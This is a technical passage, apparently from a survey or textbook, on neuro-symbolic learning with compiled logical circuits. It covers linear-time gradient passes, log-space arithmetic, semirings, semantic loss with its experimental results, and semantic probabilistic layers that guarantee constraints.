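Some leaves can hold ordinary parameters instead of network outputs. *Semirings for Probabilistic and Neuro-Symbolic Logic Programming* (Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the grass is wet if the weather is cloudy and humid or if the sprinkler is on. A network estimates the chance of clouds from temperature and air pressure, while the chance of humidity is a single learnable number. If the grass is in fact wet, the derivative of the loss is −0.54 for clouds and −0.41 for humidity. The derivative for clouds is backpropagated through the network, while the derivative for humidity is used to update the learnable number directly.

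### Why both passes take linear time

Darwiche measures the size of a circuit by its number of connections. The upward pass visits every node after its inputs and uses each connection once. If several nodes share a subcircuit, the program computes its value once and stores it. The downward pass visits every node before its inputs and again uses each connection once. Let δ(v) be the derivative of the value at the top with respect to a node v. When v feeds into several nodes, their contributions add up by the chain rule, as in *Evaluating influence diagrams with decision circuits* (2012):

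$$\delta(v) = \sum_{u} \delta(u)\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

Here u runs over the nodes that v feeds into. The larger circuit for the running formula, which comes from branching on a, computes a × (not b + b × c) + not a × (b × c). Both branches use the node b × c, so its derivative is the sum of 0.5 through a and 0.5 through "not a", which is 1. The leaves b and c then have derivatives of 0.25 and 0.1, as in the smaller circuit.

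Product nodes with many inputs could make differentiation take more than linear time. The derivative of a product with respect to one input is the product of all the others, and computing these separately for k inputs takes about k² multiplications. Dividing the node's value by each input would be faster, but it fails when an input is 0. Maene and De Raedt (2025), in *The Gradient of Algebraic Model Counting*, instead use two running products, one from each end. For the inputs u, v and w, these are (1, u, uv) and (vw, w, 1), and multiplying them position by position gives vw, uw and uv. Time is then proportional to the number of connections, and memory to the number of nodes.

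Maene and De Raedt compiled 100 formulas from the 2021 Model Counting Competition with D4 and timed the gradient computation. Computing every product separately took 289 milliseconds on average, while using running products took 19.8 milliseconds. Adding shortcuts such as division wherever they were safe reduced the average to 7.8 milliseconds. PyTorch, a deep learning library that derives the downward pass automatically, took 7,662 milliseconds, and its competitor JAX ran out of memory at 16 GB. Neither library is designed for so many small, irregular steps, but later software reorganizes the circuit so that they can run it in parallel.

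Second derivatives take more computation than first derivatives. They would allow training with Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the loss and often needs fewer steps. However, Maene and De Raedt prove that, in general, no circuit of a size proportional to the original can compute a Newton step.

### The derivative as a difference between two counts

The derivatives have a simple logical meaning. In every satisfying assignment, a variable x is either true or false, so the weighted model count splits into two parts:

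$$\mathrm{WMC}(\varphi) = w(x)\,\mathrm{WMC}(\varphi \mid x) + w(\neg x)\,\mathrm{WMC}(\varphi \mid \neg x)$$

Here φ | x is the formula with x set to true, and φ | ¬x is the formula with x set to false. For a sigmoid output p, the two weights are p and 1 − p, and neither of the remaining counts contains p. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{WMC}(\varphi)}{\partial p} = \mathrm{WMC}(\varphi \mid x) - \mathrm{WMC}(\varphi \mid \neg x)$$

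If a is true, (not b or c) remains, which has probability 0.925. If a is false, b and c must both be true, which has probability 0.025. The difference, 0.9, is the derivative with respect to the probability of a. The same identity gives 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25 for b and 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 for c. Maene and colleagues use the identity to show that computing a derivative exactly is as hard as counting, and that even approximating it is NP-hard in general.

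The difference also shows how often a variable decides whether the formula holds. Here a matters only when b is false, which has probability 0.9, and c matters only when b is true, which has probability 0.1. Changing b from false to true makes the formula true when c is true and a is false (probability 0.125) and makes it false when a is true and c is false (probability 0.375), so the derivative with respect to b is 0.125 − 0.375 = −0.25.

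Since neither count contains p, the formula's probability is linear in any single output. The derivative therefore gives the exact effect of changing one output by any amount. For example, raising P(b) by 0.1 always lowers the probability by 0.025. When several outputs change together, their effects interact, and the derivatives give only an approximation.

Applying the identity directly would take two evaluations of the circuit per variable, whereas one downward pass gives every derivative. *A Differential Approach to Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Darwiche, 2013, a reissue of work from the early 2000s) uses the derivatives to answer "what if" questions. Once some observations are entered at the leaves, two passes over the circuit give the probability that the observations would have had if one of them had been different. A single division then gives the probability of each unobserved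 variable. Simpler methods had to repeat the whole computation for each variable.

Reading WMC(φ | x) from the derivative at a single leaf requires a smooth circuit. The circuit in the running example is not smooth. Its leaf a has derivative 0.9, and it has no leaf "not a". After smoothing, a has derivative 0.925 and "not a" has derivative 0.025, which are the correct counts. If the missing leaf counts as 0, the difference between the two derivatives is 0.9 in both circuits, so either circuit gives the right gradient for sigmoid outputs.

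### What the gradient does to each output

The gradient takes an even simpler form at the logits. Let z be the logit of x and p = P(x) its sigmoid output. By the definition of conditional probability, P(x | φ) = p × WMC(φ | x) / WMC(φ), and the same holds for "not x" with 1 − p. Multiplying the derivative of −log WMC by the slope p(1 − p) then gives

$$\frac{\partial(-\log \mathrm{WMC}(\varphi))}{\partial z} = -\,\frac{p(1-p)\,\big[\mathrm{WMC}(\varphi \mid x) - \mathrm{WMC}(\varphi \mid \neg x)\big]}{\mathrm{WMC}(\varphi)}$$

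$$= -\big[(1-p)\,P(x \mid \varphi) - p\,(1 - P(x \mid \varphi))\big] = P(x) - P(x \mid \varphi)$$

In the running example, the satisfying assignments in which a is true have a total weight of 0.4625 out of 0.475, so P(a | φ) = 0.974 and the gradient is 0.5 − 0.974 = −0.474. The gradient is 0.1 − 0.053 = 0.047 for b and 0.25 − 0.289 = −0.039 for c. These are the values in the last column of the table above.

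A sigmoid output trained on an ordinary 0 or 1 label y has the gradient p − y. When a formula is used instead of a label, y is replaced by P(x | φ), the probability of x given that the formula holds, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Each step moves the output toward this target. The target depends on the network's other outputs, so it changes as they improve. Expectation-maximization, an older method for learning from incomplete data, fills in missing labels with the same conditional probabilities before it updates the parameters. Maene and De Raedt show that the downward pass can compute these probabilities.

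The gradient has the same form for the logits of a softmax group, with one target per alternative. In the MNIST addition example with the sum 3, an untrained network gives each digit a probability of 0.1. Given the sum, the first digit is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probability 0.25 each. The gradient is 0.1 − 0.25 = −0.15 for each of these four digits and 0.1 for each of the other six, so a gradient step doesn't favor any of the four over the others.

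When the formula does not affect the probability of x, P(x | φ) equals P(x) and the gradient is zero. When the formula requires x but the network gives x a probability of 0.01, the gradient is −0.99, close to the largest possible magnitude. Without the logarithm in the loss, the gradient at every logit would be multiplied by the formula's probability, which is only 0.04 for the untrained digit network.

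### Log space

A formula's probability may be too small for the computer to represent. Maene and colleagues give the example of a formula with n variables and only one satisfying assignment. If every network output is 0.5, the formula's probability is 2^−n. With 200 variables that is about 6 × 10^−61, while the smallest positive number in single precision, a common format for training networks, is about 10^−45. The upward pass therefore returns 0, the loss becomes infinite, and computing the gradient requires dividing by 0.

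Storing logarithms avoids this, since the logarithm of 2^−200 is an unremarkable −138.6. Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2024), in *KLAY*, describe it as the usual practice for arithmetic circuits. Products become sums of logarithms. A sum becomes an operation called log-sum-exp, which for two inputs u and v is

$$\log(e^u + e^v) = m + \log(e^{u-m} + e^{v-m}), \qquad m = \max(u, v)$$

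Subtracting the maximum turns the largest term into e^0 = 1, so the sum inside the logarithm can't round to 0. In the running example, the two products have logarithms −3.6889 and −0.7985. The result is −0.7985 + log(0.0556 + 1) = −0.7444, the logarithm of 0.475, so the loss is 0.7444.

Implementations should compute the logarithms directly from the logits. A logit of z = 20 gives a sigmoid output p so close to 1 that single precision rounds it to exactly 1, which makes log(1 − p) minus infinity. The equivalent expression −log(1 + e^z) gives the correct value, about −20.

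In log space, the downward pass computes how the logarithm at the top changes with the logarithm at each node. A product passes its derivative unchanged to each input, and a sum divides its derivative among its inputs in proportion to their values. At the top of the running circuit, b × c gets 0.025/0.475 = 0.053 and "not b" × a gets 0.947. In a smooth circuit, the derivative at a leaf is the probability of that literal given the formula. Smoothing the running circuit also sends half of the 0.053 to a, which brings its total to 0.974, the target in the logit gradient. Using logarithms adds a modest amount of computation time. In the timings by Maene and De Raedt, a gradient took 13.9 milliseconds with logarithms and 7.8 without.

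### Semirings

Log space keeps the circuit and changes only the arithmetic. Other changes of arithmetic make the same circuit answer different questions. Kimmig, Van den Broeck and De Raedt (2012), in *Algebraic Model Counting*, generalize the weighted model count to

$$\mathrm{AMC}(\varphi; \alpha) = \bigoplus_{x \models \varphi} \; \bigotimes_{\ell \in x} \alpha(\ell)$$

where ⊕ replaces the sum, ⊗ replaces the product, and α gives each literal a label, which need not be a number. The two operations and their possible values must form a commutative semiring. Order and grouping must not matter for either operation, and each must have a neutral element, as 0 is for addition and 1 for multiplication. Multiplying by the "zero" must give the "zero", and ⊗ must distribute over ⊕.

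Distributivity lets a circuit multiply by a common factor once. Ordinary arithmetic can replace xy + xz with x(y + z), and for non-negative numbers max(xy, xz) equals x × max(y, z). A semiring need not have subtraction, so a program can't always compute the value of "not f" as 1 minus the value of f. *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting* (2025) therefore requires negation normal form for semiring evaluation, with "not" only at the leaves.

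All the queries below work on decomposable circuits. They differ in whether they also need determinism and smoothness:

| Query | ⊕ | ⊗ | Labels of x and not x | Deterministic? | Smooth? | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the formula be true? | or | and | true, true | no | no | yes |
| Number of satisfying assignments | + | × | 1, 1 | yes | yes | 4 |
| Probability of the formula | + | × | p, 1 − p | yes | no | 0.475 |
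| Probability of the most probable satisfying assignment | max | × | p, 1 − p | no | yes | 0.3375 |
| Gradient with respect to P(a) | pairwise sum | product rule | pairs, explained below | yes | no | 0.9 |

Kimmig and colleagues trace these requirements to two properties of ⊕. Determinism keeps a sum from counting the same assignment twice. Repetition doesn't change a maximum, since max(x, x) = x, so finding the most probable assignment doesn't require determinism. A system that needs only this assignment can therefore use a non-deterministic circuit, which may be exponentially smaller.

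Smoothness is unnecessary when the labels of x and "not x" combine under ⊕ to the neutral element of ⊗. The labels p and 1 − p do this under addition, since they sum to 1, but usually not under a maximum. On the unsmoothed running circuit, replacing the sum with a maximum gives max(0.025, 0.45) = 0.45, which isn't the weight of any assignment. The smooth circuit multiplies 0.45 by max(0.25, 0.75), which gives 0.3375. To recover the assignment with this weight, a program works down from the top of the circuit, following the larger input at every maximum. Here it finds a = true, b = false and c = false.

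Maene and De Raedt generalize the downward pass too, defining the derivative for a literal as the algebraic model count of the formula with that literal set to true. This definition works even for whole numbers or truth values, where functions have no slopes. With every label equal to 1, the smooth circuit from the running example gives a derivative of 3 for a and 1 for "not a", since a is true in three of the four satisfying assignments.

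### The gradient semiring

A semiring can also produce the gradient during the upward pass. In the gradient semiring, every value is a pair (p, g) of a probability and its gradient, and the two operations are

$$(p_1, g_1) \oplus (p_2, g_2) = (p_1 + p_2,\; g_1 + g_2)$$

$$(p_1, g_1) \otimes (p_2, g_2) = (p_1 p_2,\; p_1 g_2 + p_2 g_1)$$

The second entries follow the ordinary sum and product rules of calculus. A leaf whose probability doesn't depend on any learnable value has gradient 0. A learnable leaf has a 1 in its own position, and its negation has a −1 there. With the positions in the order a, b, c, the running circuit gives:

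| Node | Probability | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | (1, 0, 0) |
| b | 0.1 | (0, 1, 0) |
| not b | 0.9 | (0, −1, 0) |
| c | 0.25 | (0, 0, 1) |
| b and c | 0.025 | (0, 0.25, 0.1) |
| not b and a | 0.45 | (0.9, −0.5, 0) |
| Whole formula | 0.475 | (0.9, −0.25, 0.1) |

Manhaeve and colleagues trained the original DeepProbLog with this semiring. Any program that evaluates circuits over semirings can use it to compute gradients without a separate downward pass. However, every node then carries one derivative for each learnable leaf, so with a thousand such leaves each operation handles a thousand numbers. A downward pass computes the same gradient with one number per node, so it is better for circuits with many network outputs.

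## The circuit as a training loss

Semantic loss turns the probability of a formula into a number that training can minimize. For a formula φ and network outputs p, it is

$$L(\varphi, p) = -\log \mathrm{WMC}(\varphi; p)$$

The loss is 0 when the formula is certain to hold and grows without limit as its probability approaches 0. Xu and colleagues add it to whatever loss the network already uses:

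$$\text{total loss} = \text{existing loss} + w \times \text{semantic loss}$$

The existing loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. The weight w sets the balance between the two losses, and practitioners tune it on held-out data. The network's architecture stays the same, and a user can discard the circuit after training.

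### The axioms behind the loss

Many functions of the outputs are 0 for valid outputs and positive for invalid ones. Xu and colleagues listed the properties such a loss should have and proved that only semantic loss has them all, up to a constant factor. The main ones are:

- Monotonicity: if α implies β, the loss for α is at least as high as the loss for β.
- Identity: if every output is exactly 0 or 1 and the formula requires precisely those values, the loss is 0.
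- Agreement with cross-entropy: for the formula x, the loss is proportional to −log p, and for "not x" it is proportional to −log(1 − p).
- Independence: if two formulas share no variables, the loss for both together is the sum of their separate losses.
- Exclusivity: if α and β can't both be true, then, on a suitable scale, e^(−L) for "α or β" is the sum of e^(−L) for α and e^(−L) for β.

Equivalent formulas get equal losses because each implies the other, so monotonicity applies in both directions.

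The formula for the loss follows in three steps. First, cross-entropy fixes the loss of each literal. Second, a complete assignment is a conjunction of literals over different variables, so its loss is the sum of their losses, which is the negative logarithm of the product of their weights. Third, any formula is an "or" over its satisfying assignments, which exclude each other, so their weights add up to the WMC. The derivation depends heavily on the exclusivity axiom, which already requires e^(−L) to behave like a probability. The theorem determines which loss to use if one accepts the probabilistic interpretation, but it doesn't show that this loss trains networks best.

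Ordinary language model training is a special case of training with semantic loss. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) treats a text as a conjunction of predictions, one per token, and the semantic loss of that conjunction is the usual cross-entropy. The paper uses semantic loss with richer formulas to evaluate language models.

### Learning from unlabeled images

For the rule that exactly one of n classes is true, the loss is

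$$L = -\log \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \prod_{j \neq i} (1 - p_j)$$

The loss reaches 0 only when one output, no matter which, is 1 and the rest are 0, so an image without a label can contribute to training. Suppose three sigmoid outputs are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The probability that exactly one class is true is 0.378 + 0.108 + 0.028 = 0.514. The gradient at each logit is the output minus its probability given the formula, which gives −0.135, 0.090 and 0.046. A training step raises the leading class and lowers the other two. If all three outputs were 1/3, every gradient would be 0, because the formula treats all classes the same. The labeled images have to create the initial preference for a class, which the unlabeled images then strengthen.

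Semantic loss gives negated literals the weight 1 − p even for softmax outputs, so the loss is lower when the network confidently chooses one class. If the negated literals had weight 1, the rule would always have probability 1, because softmax outputs sum to 1, and the loss would provide no training signal. Confidence on unlabeled images helps because images of the same class tend to form clusters. To be confident about all the images, a network has to place the boundaries between classes in the gaps between clusters.

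Xu and colleagues tested this in 2018 on MNIST. They kept the labels of 100 training images, balanced across the ten digits, and removed the labels from the rest. They trained a fully connected network for 20 epochs with w = 0.005 and repeated each experiment ten times.

| Training method | Accuracy, 100 labels | Accuracy, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled images only | 78.5% | 94.3% |
| Self-training on the network's own confident predictions | 72.6% | 87.4% |
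| Entropy regularization | 96.3% | 98.3% |
| Semantic loss | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| Ladder network, the best earlier method | 98.9% | 99.2% |

With 100 labels on MNIST, entropy regularization produced about nine tenths of the gain. It rewards confident predictions without using any formula, so most of the improvement came from rewarding confidence rather than from the logical constraint. With every label, semantic loss made almost no difference, since a network that fits its training labels already picks one class per image.

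The gains carried over to harder images. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, accuracy with 100 labels rose from 69.5% to 86.7%, compared with 81.5% for the ladder network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, accuracy with 4,000 labels rose from 77.1% to 81.8%, though this result comes from a single run. Another method soon exceeded it by about five points.

### Grid paths and sushi rankings

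The exactly-one rule is simple enough that a network can learn it from labels alone. Xu and colleagues therefore added two tasks with harder rules and a full label for every training example.

In the first experiment, the network had to find the shortest path between two points on a 4×4 grid from which the researchers had randomly removed a third of the connections. The input marked the endpoints and the removed connections, and each of the 24 outputs indicated whether a connection belonged to the path. The formula required the chosen connections to form a path between the endpoints that visits no point twice. The researchers used 60% of the 1,600 examples for training.

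The second task used rankings of ten types of sushi by 5,000 people. The network received each person's order for six types and predicted the order of the other four. It had 16 outputs, one for each combination of sushi type and position. Only 24 of the 65,536 ways to set these outputs to 0 or 1 represent valid orders.

| Task and method | Whole output correct | Output valid | Individual labels correct |
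|---|---|---|---|
| Grid paths, plain network | 5.6% | 7.0% | 85.9% |
| Grid paths, semantic loss | 28.5% | 69.9% | 83.1% |
| Sushi rankings, plain network | 1.0% | 2.7% | 75.8% |
| Sushi rankings, semantic loss | 13.6% | 55.3% | 72.4% |

Per-label accuracy fell because the best answers for the individual labels may not form a valid order. A correct sushi ranking has four true outputs and twelve false ones, so a network that outputs "false" 16 times gets 75% of the labels right without ever producing an order. The plain network did only slightly better than that. When a type's position is uncertain, every position has a probability below 0.5, so "false" is the safest answer for each. Semantic loss penalizes this answer and pushes the network to produce an order. Mistakes then lower accuracy more, since each misplaced type makes two labels wrong. Swapping two types in an otherwise correct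 order gives 75% again, and misplacing every type gives 50%.

*Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2022) likewise notes that the per-label score ignores validity and favors methods that treat labels as independent. The first two columns matter more for a route or a ranking, which is useful only as a whole.

### Confidence among valid outputs

Semantic loss depends only on the total probability the network gives to the valid outputs, not on how it divides that probability among them. In the running formula, for example, if a and c have probability 1, the loss is 0 even when b has probability 0.5. The network can therefore satisfy the rule with certainty while its output gives no indication of whether b is true.

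Entropy measures this uncertainty. It is 0 when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. Reducing the entropy of all outputs, as in the MNIST comparison, can make a network confident in an invalid answer. Ahmed, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Entropy Regularization*, instead reduce the entropy among valid outputs only:

$$H(\varphi) = -\sum_{x \models \varphi} P(x \mid \varphi)\, \log P(x \mid \varphi)$$

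Training minimizes this term together with the semantic loss. Computing it is as hard as counting in general, but a smooth, deterministic and decomposable circuit gives it in linear time. After one upward pass for the probabilities, a second pass computes the entropy of each node:

1. A literal has entropy 0.
2. An "and" has the sum of the entropies of its inputs, because they are independent.
3. An "or" has the entropy of the choice among its inputs, plus the average entropy of the inputs, weighted by their shares of the probability.

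With the outputs 0.5, 0.1 and 0.25, the two branches of the running circuit have shares of 0.053 and 0.947. The choice between them has entropy 0.206. The branch with b leaves a open, which has entropy 0.693, and the branch with "not b" leaves c open, which has entropy 0.562. The total is 0.206 + 0.053 × 0.693 + 0.947 × 0.562 = 0.775, out of a maximum of 1.386 for four assignments. Without smoothing, the calculation would leave out the uncertainty about a and c. The 2022 pseudocode lacks a minus sign in the third step. *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2024) gives the correct version.

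The 2022 experiments repeated the grid and sushi tasks and added a shortest-route task on 12×12 Warcraft maps. Each cell gives the share of outputs that were entirely correct, followed by the share that were valid.

| Task | Plain network | Semantic loss | With entropy of all outputs | With entropy of valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid paths | 5.6%, 7.0% | 28.5%, 69.9% | 29.0%, 75.2% | 30.1%, 91.6% |
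| Sushi rankings | 1.0%, 2.7% | 15.0%, 69.8% | 17.5%, 80.2% | 18.2%, 96.0% |
| Warcraft routes | 44.8%, 56.9% | 50.9%, 67.4% | 51.5%, 67.7% | 55.0%, 69.8% |

Validity rises because when a network puts nearly all its probability on one valid assignment, every output is close to 0 or 1, and rounding gives that assignment. Correctness rises much less, so most of the newly valid paths and rankings are still wrong. With semantic loss alone, 69.8% of sushi rankings were valid, up from 55.3% in 2018, so the results depend partly on how researchers train the network.

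The same paper tested extraction of facts from text, where rules limit which types of entity each relation can connect. With three labeled examples per relation in the ACE05 dataset, the plain network had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 4.9. The score was 12.0 with semantic loss and 14.7 with the entropy of valid outputs. Semantic loss beat product fuzzy logic in 12 of the 14 combinations of dataset and number of labels, usually by a few points.

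### Encouragement without a guarantee

A loss changes the network's parameters during training but is not applied when the trained network makes a prediction. Even in the best grid result, about one path in twelve was invalid. This is because the existing loss may pull the outputs in another direction, the network may behave differently on new inputs, and a prediction can break the rule even when the semantic loss is almost 0.

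A low loss does not guarantee that the rounded outputs satisfy the constraint. Suppose a rule requires at least one of fifty outputs to be true, and the network gives each a probability of 0.1. The rule then holds with probability 1 − 0.9^50 = 0.995, and the loss is only 0.005, but rounding sets all fifty outputs to false and breaks the rule. The gradient at each logit is about −0.0005, so training raises these probabilities only slowly. Guaranteeing that predictions satisfy the rule requires building it into the prediction step, for instance with an output layer that gives invalid outputs probability 0.

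Raising w doesn't provide a guarantee either, and it can have side effects. The 2024 overview describes a network trained to generate Super Mario Bros. levels that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. The semantic loss penalized pipe pieces that didn't fit the pieces next to them. With a large w, the generator learned to leave out pipes, which satisfies the rule, or to always put them in the same places. The researchers solved this by training without the semantic loss at first, then adding it and gradually increasing w. The share of valid levels almost doubled, while the levels kept about 82% of their pipe tiles.

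### Results from 2026

Recent work applies the loss to ontologies, which define classes, relations and the rules that connect them. An ontology may state, for example, that only artists can influence other artists, so a record label can't influence a band. In *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies*, Lazzari, Presutti and Vergari (2026) generated an ontology with ten classes and five relations and trained networks on 1,000 synthetic examples. On one dataset, semantic loss raised the share of consistent predictions from 29.1% to between 97.8% and 99.3%, depending on w, but the share of entirely correct predictions stayed at about 13%. Precision rose slightly and recall fell, so the network may have become consistent partly by predicting fewer relations, much as the game generator left out pipes.

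Lazzari and colleagues see a trade-off in which a higher w makes predictions more consistent but less often correct. The differences in correctness are about the size of the variation between runs, so the evidence for the trade-off is weak. When the researchers supplied the classes and the network predicted only the relations, semantic loss did not clearly improve consistency.

A broader test comes from Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, who trained the same networks with and without semantic loss on 18 tasks, with w = 1. These are five of the tasks with the most room for improvement:

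| Task | Valid, plain | Valid, semantic loss | F1, plain | F1, semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi rankings | 6% | 88% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Sudoku | 11% | 23% | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Driving scenes (ROAD-R) | 65% | 81% | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Warcraft routes | 86% | 91% | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Patterns of colored shapes | 19% | 21% | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The benefit ranges from very large to almost none, and F1 barely changes except on Sudoku. Some of the variation is chance. Sudoku validity reached about 42% with one formula and 23% with an equivalent one, although equivalent formulas have the same loss.

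Bortolotti and colleagues also had language models write the formulas from descriptions in English. Correct formulas worked as well as those from experts. One formula was so strict that it allowed only 2% of the valid assignments, and it lowered validity by 23 percentage points. Formulas that were too permissive did less harm to validity, since the network still learned from the labels to avoid many invalid outputs. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) proposes limiting the damage from wrong rules by giving each soft rule a weight, so that an assignment that breaks the rule becomes less probable but not impossible.

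Semantic loss can also use partial labels. In *Neuro-symbolic learning over OWL 2 DL via consequence-based compilation to differentiable circuits*, Mashkova, Mohammedsaleh and colleagues (2026) compute the probability that the ontology and the known facts about an example both hold. They trained a network on pairs of handwritten digits from 0 to 4, in which the second digit always follows the first and 0 follows 4. The labels gave this relation and some facts about whether the digits were even or prime, but never the digits themselves. Digit accuracy was 99%, compared with 25% for a network trained without the ontology.

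When the labels contained only the successor relation, accuracy was 18%, no better than chance. Shifting every digit by the same amount preserves the relation, so five different readings of the images fit the labels equally well, and the loss does not favor the correct one. Memory was a separate problem. Compiling a full ontology of pizzas and their toppings ran out of memory even for a single pizza, so the researchers had to reduce it to a fragment with two toppings, where accuracy on the unlabeled pizza classes rose from 45% to 92%.

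## The circuit as an output layer that guarantees the constraint

Semantic loss is applied only during training, so the finished network can still output a broken path or an impossible ranking. In 2022 Ahmed and colleagues made the circuit the last layer of the network. Their semantic probabilistic layer (SPL) replaces the usual sigmoid outputs. It gives every complete assignment a probability, which is exactly 0 if the assignment breaks the formula.

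### Removing the invalid outputs

For an input x and an assignment y, the layer computes

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{q(y \mid x)\; c(y)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} q(y \mid x)\; c(y)$$

Here q is a distribution whose parameters come from the network, and c is the compiled constraint circuit, which returns 1 if y satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by c(y) therefore gives every invalid assignment probability 0, whatever the input and even before training. Dividing by Z, the total probability that q gives to valid assignments, makes the remaining probabilities sum to 1.

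Take two outputs, cat and animal, with the rule "if cat, then animal". Suppose q treats the outputs as independent and the network assigns probability 0.7 to cat and 0.4 to animal.

| Cat | Animal | q | c | q × c | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.28 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.483 |
| true | false | 0.42 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| false | true | 0.12 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.207 |
| false | false | 0.18 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.310 |
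| Total | | 1 | | 0.58 | 1 |

Rounding the network's own outputs would predict "cat" without "animal". The SPL gives that combination probability 0 and predicts "cat and animal", the most probable assignment left. It has to choose all the labels together, because rounding each new probability separately could still break the rule, as it can after training with semantic loss.

Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct assignment y*:

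$$-\log p(y^* \mid x) = -\log q(y^* \mid x) + \log Z(x)$$

With independent outputs, the first term is ordinary cross-entropy and Z is the weighted model count. The logarithm of this count has the opposite sign in semantic loss, which trains the network to move probability from invalid outputs to valid ones. An SPL already excludes invalid outputs, so the network only has to make the correct output more probable than the other valid ones.

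The gradient at each logit is P(x | φ) − y, where P(x | φ) is the output's probability given the formula and y is its label. If the photo shows a cat, the gradient for "cat" is 0.483 − 1 = −0.517, compared with −0.3 under cross-entropy alone. For "animal" it is −0.310 instead of −0.6, because the rule makes "animal" more likely.

### Learned distributions with dependent outputs

Independent outputs are often too simple, even after renormalization. Suppose there is a third output, dog, with the rule "if dog, then animal", and a blurred photo shows either a cat or a dog, with equal probability, but not both. The rules allow an animal to be both or neither, so cat and dog remain independent when animal is true. At best, the layer gives each of them probability 0.5, which wastes a quarter of the probability on "both" and another quarter on "neither".

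A probabilistic circuit can represent the dependence. It has the same sums and products as before, but its sums have learned weights. A weighted sum acts as a mixture. In this example, one component can make cat certain and the other can make dog certain, with a weight of 0.5 each. The simplest useful choice for q is a mixture of M distributions with independent outputs:

$$q(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \omega_i(x) \prod_{j} q_i(y_j \mid x)$$

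A small "gating" network computes the weights ω and the leaf probabilities from the features that the main network extracts, so both vary with the input. It uses a sigmoid for each leaf probability and a softmax for the weights of each sum. Larger probabilistic circuits nest such mixtures at several levels.

### Why the two circuits must split their variables alike

Computing Z from its definition requires going through every assignment. An SPL avoids this by building a single circuit for q × c. If this product circuit is smooth and decomposable, one upward pass gives Z.

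The construction combines the two circuits node by node. For two sums, it pairs every input of one with every input of the other, just as (u + v)(s + t) expands into four products. For two products, the result depends on how each divides its variables. Suppose a node of q computes f(a) × g(b, c) and the matching node of the constraint computes s(a) × t(b, c). Their product regroups into a factor for a and a factor for b and c:

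$$[f(a)\, s(a)] \times [g(b,c)\, t(b,c)]$$

The two factors share no variables, so the result is decomposable. If the constraint node instead computes s(a, b) × t(c), then s links a to b while g links b to c, and the factors cannot be regrouped so that they share no variables.

Two circuits are compatible if they always split in matching ways. *A Compositional Atlas for Algebraic Circuits* (2024) proves that multiplying two compatible circuits takes time and space at most proportional to |q| × |c|, the product of their sizes. With 1,000 connections in one and 50,000 in the other, the bound is on the order of 50 million. The actual product circuit is usually smaller, according to Ahmed and colleagues. Multiplying incompatible circuits is #P-hard in general, but *Restructuring Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (Zhang, Arenas and colleagues, 2024) identifies a class of circuits that can be rearranged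 efficiently to match another vtree.

One way to get compatible circuits is to compile the constraint first and then build q along the same vtree. The mixture of independent outputs doesn't have to be built this way, because each of its products has one factor per variable, and these factors can be regrouped to match any split. *How to Turn Your Knowledge Graph Embeddings into Generative Models* (2023) calls a circuit with this property omni-compatible. For such a mixture, Z is the weighted average of M weighted model counts, so the layer in effect evaluates the constraint circuit M times with different leaf weights.

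### Finding the most probable output

If q and c are deterministic as well as compatible, their product is also deterministic. Replacing the product's sums with maxima then finds the most probable output exactly, again within |q| × |c| time. *Compositional Probabilistic and Causal Inference using Tractable Circuit Models* (2023) notes that the problem is NP-complete without determinism.

A mixture is normally not deterministic, since several components can give probability to the same assignment. Suppose two equally weighted components give three valid outputs the probabilities 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, 0.4, 0.5. The middle output is the most probable, at 0.4 against 0.3 for each of the others. Taking the maximum of the weighted probabilities instead of their sum gives 0.25, 0.2 and 0.25, so one of the other two is picked. Ahmed and colleagues accept this approximation because it is fast. It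 can miss the most probable output, but it can't return an invalid one, because invalid assignments still have value 0.

### One circuit instead of two

The layer can also do without q. In the single-circuit version, the network supplies weights for the constraint circuit's own sums. The cat rule compiles to

(animal and (cat or not cat)) or (not animal and not cat)

Suppose the network gives weight u to the branch with "animal" and weight v to "cat" within that branch. The three valid assignments have probabilities uv for "cat and animal", u(1 − v) for "animal only" and 1 − u for "neither". With u = 0.690 and v = 0.7, these match the table above. No part of the circuit produces "cat but not animal". A softmax at each sum makes its weights add to 1, so the layer needs neither the product circuit nor the division by Z. The compiled circuit is deterministic, so the most probable output can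 also be computed exactly, in time linear in |c|.

A drawback is that the compiler determines the number of weights. With dogs included, a compact circuit has one weight each for animal, cat and dog, and cat and dog are independent once animal is true. Ahmed and colleagues therefore add capacity by mixing several copies of the whole circuit or by giving individual sums several differently weighted copies. The copies allow no new assignments, so every output still satisfies the constraint. However, the sums over the copies are not deterministic, so the layer can only approximate the most probable output.

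The single-circuit version suits constraints that compile to small circuits. If the circuit is very large, the gating network has to produce an enormous number of weights from a fairly small set of features, which slows training. The two-circuit version is then better, because q can be resized without changing the constraint circuit.

### Shortest paths on Warcraft maps

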